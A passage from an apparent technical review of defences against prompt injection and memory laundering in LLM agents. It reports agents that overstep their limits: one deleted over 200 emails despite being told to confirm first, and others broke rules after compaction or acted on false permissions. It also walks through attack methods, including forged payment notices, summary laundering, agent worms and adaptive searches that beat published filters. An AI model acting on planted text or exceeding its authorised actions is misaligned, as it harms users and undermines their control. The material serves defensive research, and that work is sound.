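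Ouyang and Hou also compared labels on the whole context with checks on each argument of a tool call. They tested 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted information. Whole-context labels blocked all 13. With separate checks, the system rejected every value the attacker had supplied but still completed 9 of the actions, sometimes by substituting a value from a trusted record. In the rent example, such a system could replace the stranger's account number with the landlord's saved one. The benchmark included labels showing which records to trust, whereas a real application would have to get those labels from its tools.

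### Louck's design: fix the origin at writing

In June 2026 Louck proposed TMA-NM, in which a monitor outside the model assigns each memory an origin based on the channel it arrives through, without estimating influence. Memories from the user or a trusted tool may justify actions, the agent's own notes may only inform the agent, and outside content can't authorise actions.

These labels survive each kind of laundering. A note derived from untrusted content has no more authority than that content, even if it is reworded. A tool's output inherits the lowest trust level of anything passed into the tool, so an attacker gains no authority by having a tool echo their text. Claims from outsiders have no authority, however often they are repeated.

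The monitor enforces the labels itself instead of only showing them to the model. Evidence on whether showing them works is mixed. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites a study of seven models in which labels in the prompt reduced unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few per cent. It also cites a smaller study in which an "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection.

An outside claim can gain authority in two ways. Two trusted parties can confirm it, provided they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. Or the user can approve the exact action. That approval works once and covers one tool, one value and one amount, so changing the account number afterwards cancels it.

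In April, the assistant recalls the note made from the forged notice and proposes to pay the stranger. Louck's algorithm then runs as follows:

1. It identifies the value that matters for security, which is the stranger's account number.
2. It looks for recalled untrusted memories that support this value, and finds the March note. If it had found none, it would have allowed the payment.
3. It counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. Suppose the assistant can consult the bank's list of saved payees and a letting agency's register. Neither contains the number, so the count is zero, and two are needed.
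4. It looks for the user's approval of this exact payment. The user said only "pay the rent", so there is none.
5. It refuses the payment, and the system can ask the user to approve it.

A payment to the landlord's saved account passes at step 2 if no untrusted memory mentions that account, even though the forged note is in the context. If the landlord really has changed banks, two trusted records might confirm the new number. A private tenant often won't have two such records, so the user must decide and may believe the forgery. Louck leaves open how often two independent sources exist in practice.

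### What the three theorems state

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority by laundering it. If D(x) is the authority that the defence gives to memory x, and t is some combination of the three kinds of laundering, a malleable defence has at least one case where

D(t(x)) > D(x)

A safe system never lets a memory of untrusted origin justify a consequential action without two independent confirmations or the user's approval. The theorems are about which designs are safe in this sense:

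- **Insufficiency:** Any gate that decides by a memory's content, or by links inferred from its content, is malleable and can be made to break the safety rule. The counterexample has three steps: save untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
- **Necessity:** If the system doesn't fix the origin at writing, it can break the safety rule.
- **Sufficiency:** A gate that fixes the origin and raises authority only in the two permitted ways is not malleable and never breaks the rule.

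Louck checked all three theorems in a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. A program examined every state the model could reach, and for the third theorem, the rule held in all 3,270 states. Louck also gives an argument, partly checked by computer and partly by hand, that the third theorem holds for any number of memories and sessions.

The first theorem shows that some laundering gets past such a gate, but not how often a real attacker would succeed. The second is weaker than "necessity" suggests, because it shows only that removing one component of the model causes a failure. That doesn't rule out a different design that works without the component.

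### The benchmark, and what it compares

Louck tested five kinds of defence on eight models from six companies. The tasks included making payments and purchases, changing settings and sending data. The last two columns cover legitimate actions based on outside information, the first with confirmation from trusted parties and the second without it.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions allowed | Unconfirmed actions run without asking |
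|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring content for trust | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels within a session, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With TMA-NM, none of 192 attempts succeeded for any of the three kinds of laundering. Louck also recreated four published attacks, including Trojan Hippo. These attacks succeeded 38.2 per cent of the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM. In a test with the memory system Mem0, TMA-NM reduced the attack success rate from 50 per cent to zero. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, but the labels survived because the monitor keeps them in a separate record.

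The zeros are strong evidence that the gate works as Louck designed it to. The comparison with other defences is much weaker evidence, because Louck wrote simplified versions of them. The version of CaMeL and FIDES assumes that everything in memory is clean, so it was bound to do as badly as no defence. A system that saved its labels along with its memories would behave differently.

The lineage version treats a memory as trusted when its origin is unclear, which is also MemLineage's default. When Louck reversed this default in a smaller test, self-summary attacks fell from 78 per cent to zero. However, echoes through a trusted tool still succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and the gate blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Ouyang and Hou's main tests gave every entry in the context full weight, which should also preserve the label when content is summarised. The 47 per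 cent figure therefore applies to only one version of lineage.

TMA-NM's perfect score on legitimate actions covers only actions that trusted parties had confirmed. The user had to approve every other one. Louck considers this a small one-time burden, but it could become large for an assistant that works mostly from email. *Ask, Forget, Repair* cites a study in which filtering memories by source also cut legitimate actions from 93 to 53 per cent. The paper adds that attackers can exploit an agent's caution by planting warnings that make it withhold actions it should take.

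### Where the guarantee stops

The rule depends on correct labels at entry. If the developer marks the landlord's payment portal as trusted and somebody hacks it, the stranger's account number arrives with full authority. Louck argues that requiring two confirmations limits the damage from any one compromised source. But the algorithm counts confirmations only if an untrusted memory supports the value, so a number that came only through the hacked portal would apparently pass at step 2.

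The monitor also has to know which memory a value came from. Louck's main benchmark supplied this information. One of the supporting studies matched text instead. An attacker could evade this by disguising the value, and a model might also assemble an account number from several harmless-looking fragments. Louck proposes attaching authority to each value as it moves through the program, much as CaMeL does, but leaves this to later work.

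TMA-NM restricts only actions, as do the session labels that block sending, so an untrusted memory can still bias an answer. It protects stored memories, whereas Fei and colleagues deal with the user's own request when an agent summarises it within a session (see *Whether the record of who said what survives summarising*).

*ClawMMU* raises another problem. Restoring an agent from an old checkpoint also restores its old memories, including any whose authority has since been revoked. According to the paper, no earlier defence combines memory labels, checks on each argument, and revocations that survive such a restore.

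### Typed memory with controlled promotion

A memory system can also restrict the form of what it trusts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies attacks that spread between agents. A planted message causes an agent to save it in a file that the agent reloads on a schedule. The agent later posts the message in a shared chat channel, where other agents pick it up and do the same.

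Part of their defence divides long-term memory in two. The model may write anything to a store of candidates, but nothing there loads automatically into later sessions. Ordinary code moves a candidate c to the trusted store only if it meets five conditions, joined here by ∧, which means "and":

Promote(c) = Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ (Auth(c) ≤ A_max) ∧ (TTL(c) ≤ T_max)

The entry must fit a predefined format, come from a permitted source and apply to a permitted area. Its authority and lifetime must also stay within set limits. The model can propose an entry but can't approve it.

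A planted instruction to copy all mail to an outside address fails the first condition, because no format allows free-form instructions. An account number fits a format, so protection against attack B depends on the source condition. If only the user or the bank may supply account numbers, the forged notice stays among the candidates.

In tests on one agent framework, this and the rest of Zha and Wang's defence blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. They don't report how many useful memories the conditions reject, though they accept that typed memory is less expressive than free text. For example, a note that the landlord prefers a phone call when the rent will be late might not fit any format. TMA-NM would keep that note and let the assistant mention it, wherever it came from.

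## Whether the record of who said what survives summarising

Every defence that grants authority by origin needs a record of who said what, but each summary of a long session rewrites that record. TMA-NM and MemLineage protect memories that pass from one session to the next. Within a single session, the text at risk includes the user's own request, which a system such as Progent uses to write its policy. If a careful summary can't preserve the record, ordinary code has to keep it somewhere else.

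### What compaction does

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the program around the model has a model summarise the earlier turns, discards them and continues from the summary. This routine process is called compaction. An example in OpenAI's *Compaction* guide triggers it at 200,000 tokens. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run with the threshold set at 160,000 tokens.

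Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary into the new context as a user message. The code of eight other products, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, does the same.

A policy writer that takes the latest user message as the user's request will therefore read a model's summary instead. That summary may mix the user's words with text from documents and from an attacker.

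### A policy that follows the summary

Progent's own integrations write one policy per session. A later summary can't change a policy frozen at the first request, but the policy can't adapt to the user's later requests. In two-task sessions with no attack and no compaction, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a frozen policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used a new policy for each request in their tests, so their results are for a version of Progent that is more useful than the original but also more exposed.

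In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. When the session is later summarised, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent mistakes the summary for the user's words. It writes a suitably narrow policy and enforces it correctly, but the one transfer the policy allows is to the attacker.

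Across 100 test cases, attacks succeeded 31 times after compaction with Progent in place and 33 times against an undefended agent. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote the summaries under a prompt to preserve exact account numbers, which helps the attacker. The summary's placement also mattered. In a smaller test, a summary in the user's position led to a policy naming the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs, while one presented as a tool result changed the policy in none of 28 runs.

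Another of their tests is almost exactly the rent example. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, using the prompts from Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how many of the resulting policies allowed a payment to the attacker's account:

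| What the policy writer read | Policies by GPT-4o | Policies by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A summary, after a notice that gave the account as plain data | 290 of 320 | 189 of 320 |
| A summary, after a notice that contained an injected instruction | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| The user's own messages, after a notice that gave the account as plain data | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The user had already specified whom to pay, but the summary recorded the notice's account next to the user's, which made the payee unclear again. An agent running GPT-5.4-mini then paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs under policies written from summaries.

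Systems did better when they didn't rely on the record of who said what to determine authority. CaMeL, which attaches authority to data values, completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking runs after compaction.

### What the summary keeps and what it flags

A policy can hardly name an account that the summary left out, because the policy writer would have to guess it. If the policy has at most ℓ characters and the account number has h bits of unpredictability, then

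P(policy names the account) ≤ ℓ² / 2^h

For a 1,000-character policy and a 60-bit account number, the chance is below one in a trillion. In practice, 918 of 1,472 summaries dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the policies written from them named it.

Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary is not enough, because a policy can allow a payment without naming any payee. Of 410 banking policies written from such summaries, 78 would still have allowed the attacker's transfer. In 80 runs with open policies of this kind, the agent made the attacker's transfer or sent the attacker's message 26 times, after reading the planted text again.

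A warning in the summary helps more. When the summary kept the identifier and used a word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted", 7 of 230 policies named the identifier, compared with 349 of 536 without such a word. Adding one warning sentence to otherwise identical summaries reduced the share of policies that named it from 61 to 39 per cent.

The better models almost always write these warnings for injected instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's identifier in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. When the attacker supplied only data, the warnings mostly disappeared. In live Claude Code sessions, the summaries usually described an injected payment as an instruction the agent had declined, and the resulting policies left out the attacker's account. When the attack was only a field labelled "Rent account:", the policy allowed the rent to go to the attacker in 4 of 5 sessions.

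### The text-only bound

This difference follows from the limit on judging by text alone, which also applies to trained models. A system can accept genuine notices (p_L) more often than forgeries (p_A) only by as much as the two differ statistically:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

To prove this, note that p_L and p_A are averages of the same function of the text, p_L over genuine notices and p_A over forgeries. The total variation distance is by definition the largest possible gap between two such averages.

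Suppose 80 per cent of genuine notices and 60 per cent of forgeries quote the tenant's reference number, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. The distance between them is 0.2. A system that accepts only notices with the number accepts 80 per cent of genuine notices and 60 per cent of forgeries, and no other rule can produce a wider gap. If forgers start quoting the number as often as landlords do, the distance falls to zero, and every rule accepts forgeries as often as genuine notices.

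A model can flag an injected instruction without flagging anything legitimate, because landlords don't normally address commands to their tenants' software. But if it flags account numbers to catch forged ones, it will also flag genuine ones.

Before compaction, the bound didn't apply to an account the user had stated, because role labels separated the user's message from the notice. The summary puts both under the user's role, and neither a better summarising prompt nor a stronger policy writer can recover the lost labels from the text. Fei and colleagues therefore keep the user's words outside the summary.

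### The authenticated-request gate

Their remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs:

1. When a user message arrives, the program attaches a tag computed with a secret key. The tag covers the session, the message's place in the sequence, its origin and its exact text. Output from tools that the developer trusts can get a tag as well.
2. At compaction, a trusted component copies every tagged message word for word and adds a further tag for the complete ordered list. A model may summarise the rest for the agent.
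3. Before Progent writes the next policy, the gate checks each tag, the order of the list, and whether the list contains every tagged message so far.
4. If all the checks pass, the policy writer receives only the tagged text, while the agent reads the summary. If any check fails, the policy allows no tool calls at all.

The individual tags stop an attacker from adding a forged user message. The check on order stops an old request from appearing a second time, which could cause a second rent payment. The count stops an attacker from leaving out the user's latest message, which might be an instruction to cancel the payment.

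Fei and colleagues prove that the policy writer receives either exactly the user's messages, plus any trusted tool output, or nothing. An attacker can therefore make the gate block the agent, but can't shape the policy. The proof assumes that the agent can't reach the keys and counters and that the program correctly identifies what the user typed. Text that the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own.

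They tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo runs:

| Policy written from | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| The latest message only | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| The gate | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| The gate | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
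| The gate | The user's messages, without a summary | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| The original request, no compaction | The full transcript | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded with the gate had also succeeded without compaction. With the gate on and the summary supplied as a tool result, six policies would still have allowed the attacker's action, because the user's request did not specify the recipient. The zero in that row therefore depends partly on what the agent happened to do.

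Moving the summary out of the user's position worked about as well as the gate on these tasks. OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar design, which quotes summaries as prior context, apart from the current request. But this separation isn't enough when the request depends on something the user said earlier. In the rent test, a policy written from "pay this month's rent" alone did not restrict who could be paid in any session. The gate also supplied the earlier message containing the landlord's account, and it blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

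Checking the tags took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request, and the gate never rejected a legitimate sequence of messages in the tests. Fei and colleagues have tested the gate only on replayed sessions, not inside a commercial agent. It also can't help if the user relies on the landlord's notice for the account number.

### What OpenAI changed in Codex

Codex has a reviewer called Guardian, which checks each action with side effects against what the user authorised. According to Fei and colleagues, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user since 15 October 2026. They edited the summary in a saved session to include a false claim that the user wanted a payment sent to the attacker, then tested versions from before and after the change. The older version approved 5 of 33 such payments and the newer one approved none.

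The change doesn't help when the user delegates the decision. With unedited summaries, both versions approved 2 of 33 payments in sessions where the user had told the agent to follow the landlord's notice.

Fei and colleagues also built their own filter on the same principle. While the messages stayed within one running program, the filter gave the policy writer exactly the same text as the gate did. It failed when the program reloaded messages from a file that the agent could edit, because it accepted old user messages that an attacker had replayed there. The gate's tags are worth their extra complexity mainly when the agent can write to the store of user messages, and otherwise the program can do without them.

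Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined the earlier step, when the program hands the conversation to the summarising model. Five open-source coding agents first turned the conversation into plain text, and a forged user message entered the summary as genuine in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts. Four others, including Codex, kept each message's role in a separate field, and the attack never worked on them. Codex still lost the roles after summarising, because it placed the summary in the user's position.

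### Restrictions that disappear

The gate protects the input to the policy writer, but the agent still works from the summary. If the user has said "show me before you pay anyone" and only the model enforces that rule, the rule can be lost in summarising even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* gives this as the cause of the accident Yan recalled, in which an agent deleted more than 200 of a safety researcher's emails despite being told to confirm first.

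Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the restriction. When the restriction was repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions, so losing the restriction doesn't explain every violation. In a broader test, summarising and other ways of shortening the context kept an average of 17 per cent of such restrictions.

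*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models, and none broke a rule that was still in the context. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30 per cent of runs. The rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Models broke ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, far more often than prohibitions they already follow from training, such as not disclosing personal data. The tight word limit Chen set on the summaries probably raised the rate, since violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent as the limit fell from 300 to 15 words.

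Standard benchmarks can easily miss this loss. For the two models with the longest context windows, Salle and colleagues found that the compaction threshold made no measurable difference to task scores, because the agent could read its progress back from files. But on one benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating, and those rules existed nowhere else. In real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

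Wang's team and Chen keep the rules separate from the summary. In the Wang team's version, a small model reads only the user's messages and maintains a list of restrictions, which the program adds after each compaction. The list retained more than 90 per cent of the restrictions. On two-choice questions about what to do next, agents followed them 93 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 per cent after ordinary compaction.

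Chen's program copies the rules word for word, which brought violations back to zero using about 47 extra tokens. But when an attacker disguised a message as an update from the operator, the agent broke the rules in 17 per cent of runs. Telling the model that only the operator could change the rules reduced this to 10 per cent. Chen concludes that the authority to change the rules must be conveyed through a channel outside the text, which is also the principle behind the gate.

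### Permissions nobody gave

A model that maintains an agent's long-term memory can record a permission that never existed. In one case from the endogenous-laundering paper, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. A later stock record lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory model mistakes the record for a new permission, and the agent orders the refreshments.

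When seven models updated a structured memory step by step, they created false permissions for up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests, with no attacker involved. Agents acted on those false permissions in 99 per cent of trials. After the researchers corrected only the memory, the same agents carried out unauthorised requests in 1 of 390 trials.

Most of the errors came from updating a memory without returning to the original record. Agents took 0.8 per cent of unauthorised actions when the model wrote the memory from the full history at once, but 27.7 per cent when it updated the memory step by step. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches of messages cut this to 4.3 per cent without reducing legitimate actions overall, though the model had to read up to three times as much text. Later updates can reintroduce the errors, so the timing of a rebuild matters.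 Telling the model to record permissions only if they came from an authorised person was unreliable. It helped in procurement and finance but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, where the model produced more invalid updates and left old permissions in place.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, gave memory writers pairs of conversations containing the same fact, stated by the user in one conversation and by another source in the second. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory design, at least some memories gave the other source's claim more authority than it should have had. The remaining combination avoided this only by saving none of those claims.

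Their remedy has a model identify the message that best supports each memory. Ordinary code then gives the memory an authority label based on that message's role. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, and success on legitimate tasks hardly changed. But the method needs roles to be correct when the memory is written. In a session that Claude Code or Codex had already compacted, the summary would appear under the user's role, and the method could label the forged notice's account number as the user's own statement.

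## Whether the defences hold when the attacker adapts to them

Most of the attack success rates quoted for these defences come from attacks that somebody wrote without the defence in mind. A real attacker can study the defence, try a message, see it fail and write another. Let ASR(a) be the success rate of attack a against some defence, F the fixed set of attacks in a benchmark, and A everything an attacker could write. Because F is part of A,

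max ASR(a) over F ≤ max ASR(a) over A

If the benchmark's attacks succeed, the defence has failed. If they don't, the true rate could still be anything above theirs.

Designers can miss weaknesses in their defences even when they try to adapt the attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round 13 published defences against inputs altered to fool a classifier, although the designers had attempted adaptive tests.

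### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

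The automated attacks try some wordings and build on the most successful, much like the search Das and colleagues used in their memory tests. In the version used against agents, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades each attempt from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts. A second version uses reinforcement learning to improve the attacking model as it goes. The researchers allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, and they don't consider a defence protective if a few days of processor time can break it.

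These are their results on 80 AgentDojo cases, except for utility, which is measured on the whole benchmark. "Fixed" is the benchmark's standard attack and "search" is the adaptive one.

| Defence | Fixed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
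| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a useless filter could have appeared to give perfect protection in the standard test. The search broke the same undefended model in three-quarters of cases, typically after about 58 attempts.

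MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. The search found texts that took effect only in the real run, even before the researchers gave it a description of how MELON works. PIGuard performed best of the filters, but it reduced the agent's utility by nearly half. Many successful texts presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task, for instance under a company policy. A filter strict enough to catch such texts would also block many legitimate emails.

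The trained defences did no better. Adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96 per cent of the time, up from a reported 2 per cent for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. Most submissions failed, though. Against MELON, between 0 and 2.4 per cent worked, depending on the model.

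The setting favours the attacker in some ways. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, whereas a stranger who emails somebody's assistant usually can't, though he can practise on his own copy of the product. The researchers also counted an attack as successful even if the agent did what the attacker wanted but failed the user's task, a failure the user might notice.

### A closer look at StruQ and SecAlign

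StruQ and SecAlign first passed tests that mostly used a single planted instruction, to print a fixed word. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) instead planted a variety of tasks, such as detecting spam or answering exam questions, and scored how well the model did them from 0 to 1. Both rows for each benchmark use text optimised by a search algorithm. The text in the adaptive row also imitates the defence's reserved delimiters, using ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way.

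| Benchmark and attack | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection, standard | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| OpenPromptInjection, adaptive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-PI, standard | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-PI, adaptive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

In SecAlign's original tests, this kind of attack almost never succeeded, and much of the rise in its success rate came just from varying the planted task. The samples were small, with 50 cases on the first benchmark and 25 on the second. Imitating the delimiters didn't improve a hand-written attack on SecAlign, so knowing how a defence works isn't always enough to beat it. Both defences also lowered the model's scores on ordinary tasks. On the first benchmark, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

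*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and knows the entire prompt. Its algorithm first looks for tokens that concentrate the model's attention (its internal weighting of each part of the input) on the planted instruction, then continues with the standard search. With 20 extra tokens, the limit in SecAlign's own tests, the attack succeeded in 20 per cent of 40 cases on a defended Llama 3 model and 75 per cent on a defended Mistral model. With 35 tokens, the rates were 72.5 and 82.5 per cent.

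The standard search also did better with longer texts, with its success rate on Llama 3 rising from 12.5 to 45 per cent. An email has room for far more than 35 tokens, so a result at one length is weak evidence of what an attacker could do. Pandya and colleagues propose that designers report how quickly success rises with the attacker's budget. They concede that it is often unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the full prompt. Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model, but the search by Nasr and colleagues didn't need them.

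### The reply that models have improved

Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and defenders can reasonably argue that newer ones resist better. Nasr and colleagues suggest one reason to expect progress. Image classifiers gained some real robustness from training against attacks optimised during training, after training against a fixed collection of attacks had failed. SecPO uses roughly the same method, and its attack success rate of 8.8 per cent in its own adaptive test is a large improvement on Meta SecAlign's 96 per cent. However, the two figures come from different teams, and an independent attacker might do better against SecPO.

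Anthropic's published results also improved during 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Narisetty and colleagues, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63.0% after 100 |
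| Opus 4.6 | Coding, restricted environment | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |

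Only the two results on Gray Swan's general test are clearly comparable. Opus 4.6's results depended heavily on the task. It never failed at coding, but usually failed eventually when it operated a screen. A failure rate of zero may not hold in later tests either. Digital Applied (2026) gives rates of 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in a later coding test with adaptive attacks, though the test had probably become harder.

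Opus 5 dates from July 2026, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so these rates don't describe its newest models. Still, the improvement makes casual attacks much less likely to succeed.

A defence that blocks every attack in a test may still fail against a determined attacker. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, August 2026) reported a targeted attack on Anthropic's coding agent that worked in 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. The agent was running Opus 5 in a mode where a safety classifier replaces the user's approval of each action. An earlier test of the same mode, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks.

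The two results are compatible. When n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 720 trials, that is about 0.4 per cent. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to come out alike, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks drawn from the same collection, so neither covers an attack somebody designs afterwards.

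### How a small rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single attack attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeds with probability 0.047. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63.0 per cent, so the formula is close at ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success at a hundred.

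The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average rate is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts success in 99 per cent of scenarios after a hundred attempts, but the true figure levels off at 50 per cent. When rates differ between scenarios but stay constant across attempts, the formula gives an upper limit. Applied to the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, it gives at most about 13 per cent after a hundred. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that limit, because p then rises over successive attempts.

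A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. The 0.41 per cent for Fable 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is very robust. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, the chance of at least one success in a scenario after 200 attempts could be as high as 56 per cent.

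Attackers can also spread their attempts across victims. A forged rent notice sent to a million assistants, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of obeying it, will fool 1,000 of them on average. That average holds even if the assistants don't fail independently. But if they all run the same model, they will tend to fail together, so the number fooled might range from almost none to a great many, depending on the message.

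### Defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs. In most of their scenarios the attack was bound to fail, because agents with these designs fix their plan before reading the attacker's text. They consider this a strength, but only for a limited set of tasks. They recommend testing these designs on tasks where outside content legitimately affects what the agent does next (see *Tasks in which outside content has to decide the action*).

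An attacker can search for wording that gets just past a filter or trained model. Rewording doesn't help against a rule that compares account numbers, so the attacker has to corrupt a value the rule trusts, mislead the model that writes the policy, persuade the user to approve, or do harm through permitted calls.

Researchers have run a few adaptive tests of such designs, with mixed results. Das and colleagues optimised emails to beat the session labels that block sending, but the labels held. Branch steering usually beat CaMeL-NOVA's fixed plans, and CaMeL's designers found side channels in their own system. Narisetty and colleagues reviewed the field in June 2026 and found no standard, independent adaptive test applied across CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and the other designs.

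They ran a small one on Progent. Their attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's policy. It disguised the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, in the hope that this model would allow it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as both agent and policy writer. The results are averages over three runs:

| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
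|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held against adaptive attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about fifteen times as many model calls. Progent's designers had found utility almost unchanged with GPT-4o, so the drop in completed tasks may be because a small model writes poor policies. In the designers' own adaptive tests, about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, which agrees with the new result.

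The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The workspace tasks are uninformative here because the small model did not follow the injections in them even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the average attack success rate was 38.7 per cent without a defence, 6.4 per cent with Progent, and 4.0 per cent with Progent under the adaptive attack.

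The researchers also tried only one hand-written template, with no search to improve it. GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack that used a hand-written template, but a search then succeeded against it in 75 per cent of cases. A stronger agent might complete more of both the attacker's and the user's tasks, and a stronger policy writer might be harder to mislead. The experiment shows little more than that Progent doesn't collapse at the first attempt to adapt.

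### What would settle it

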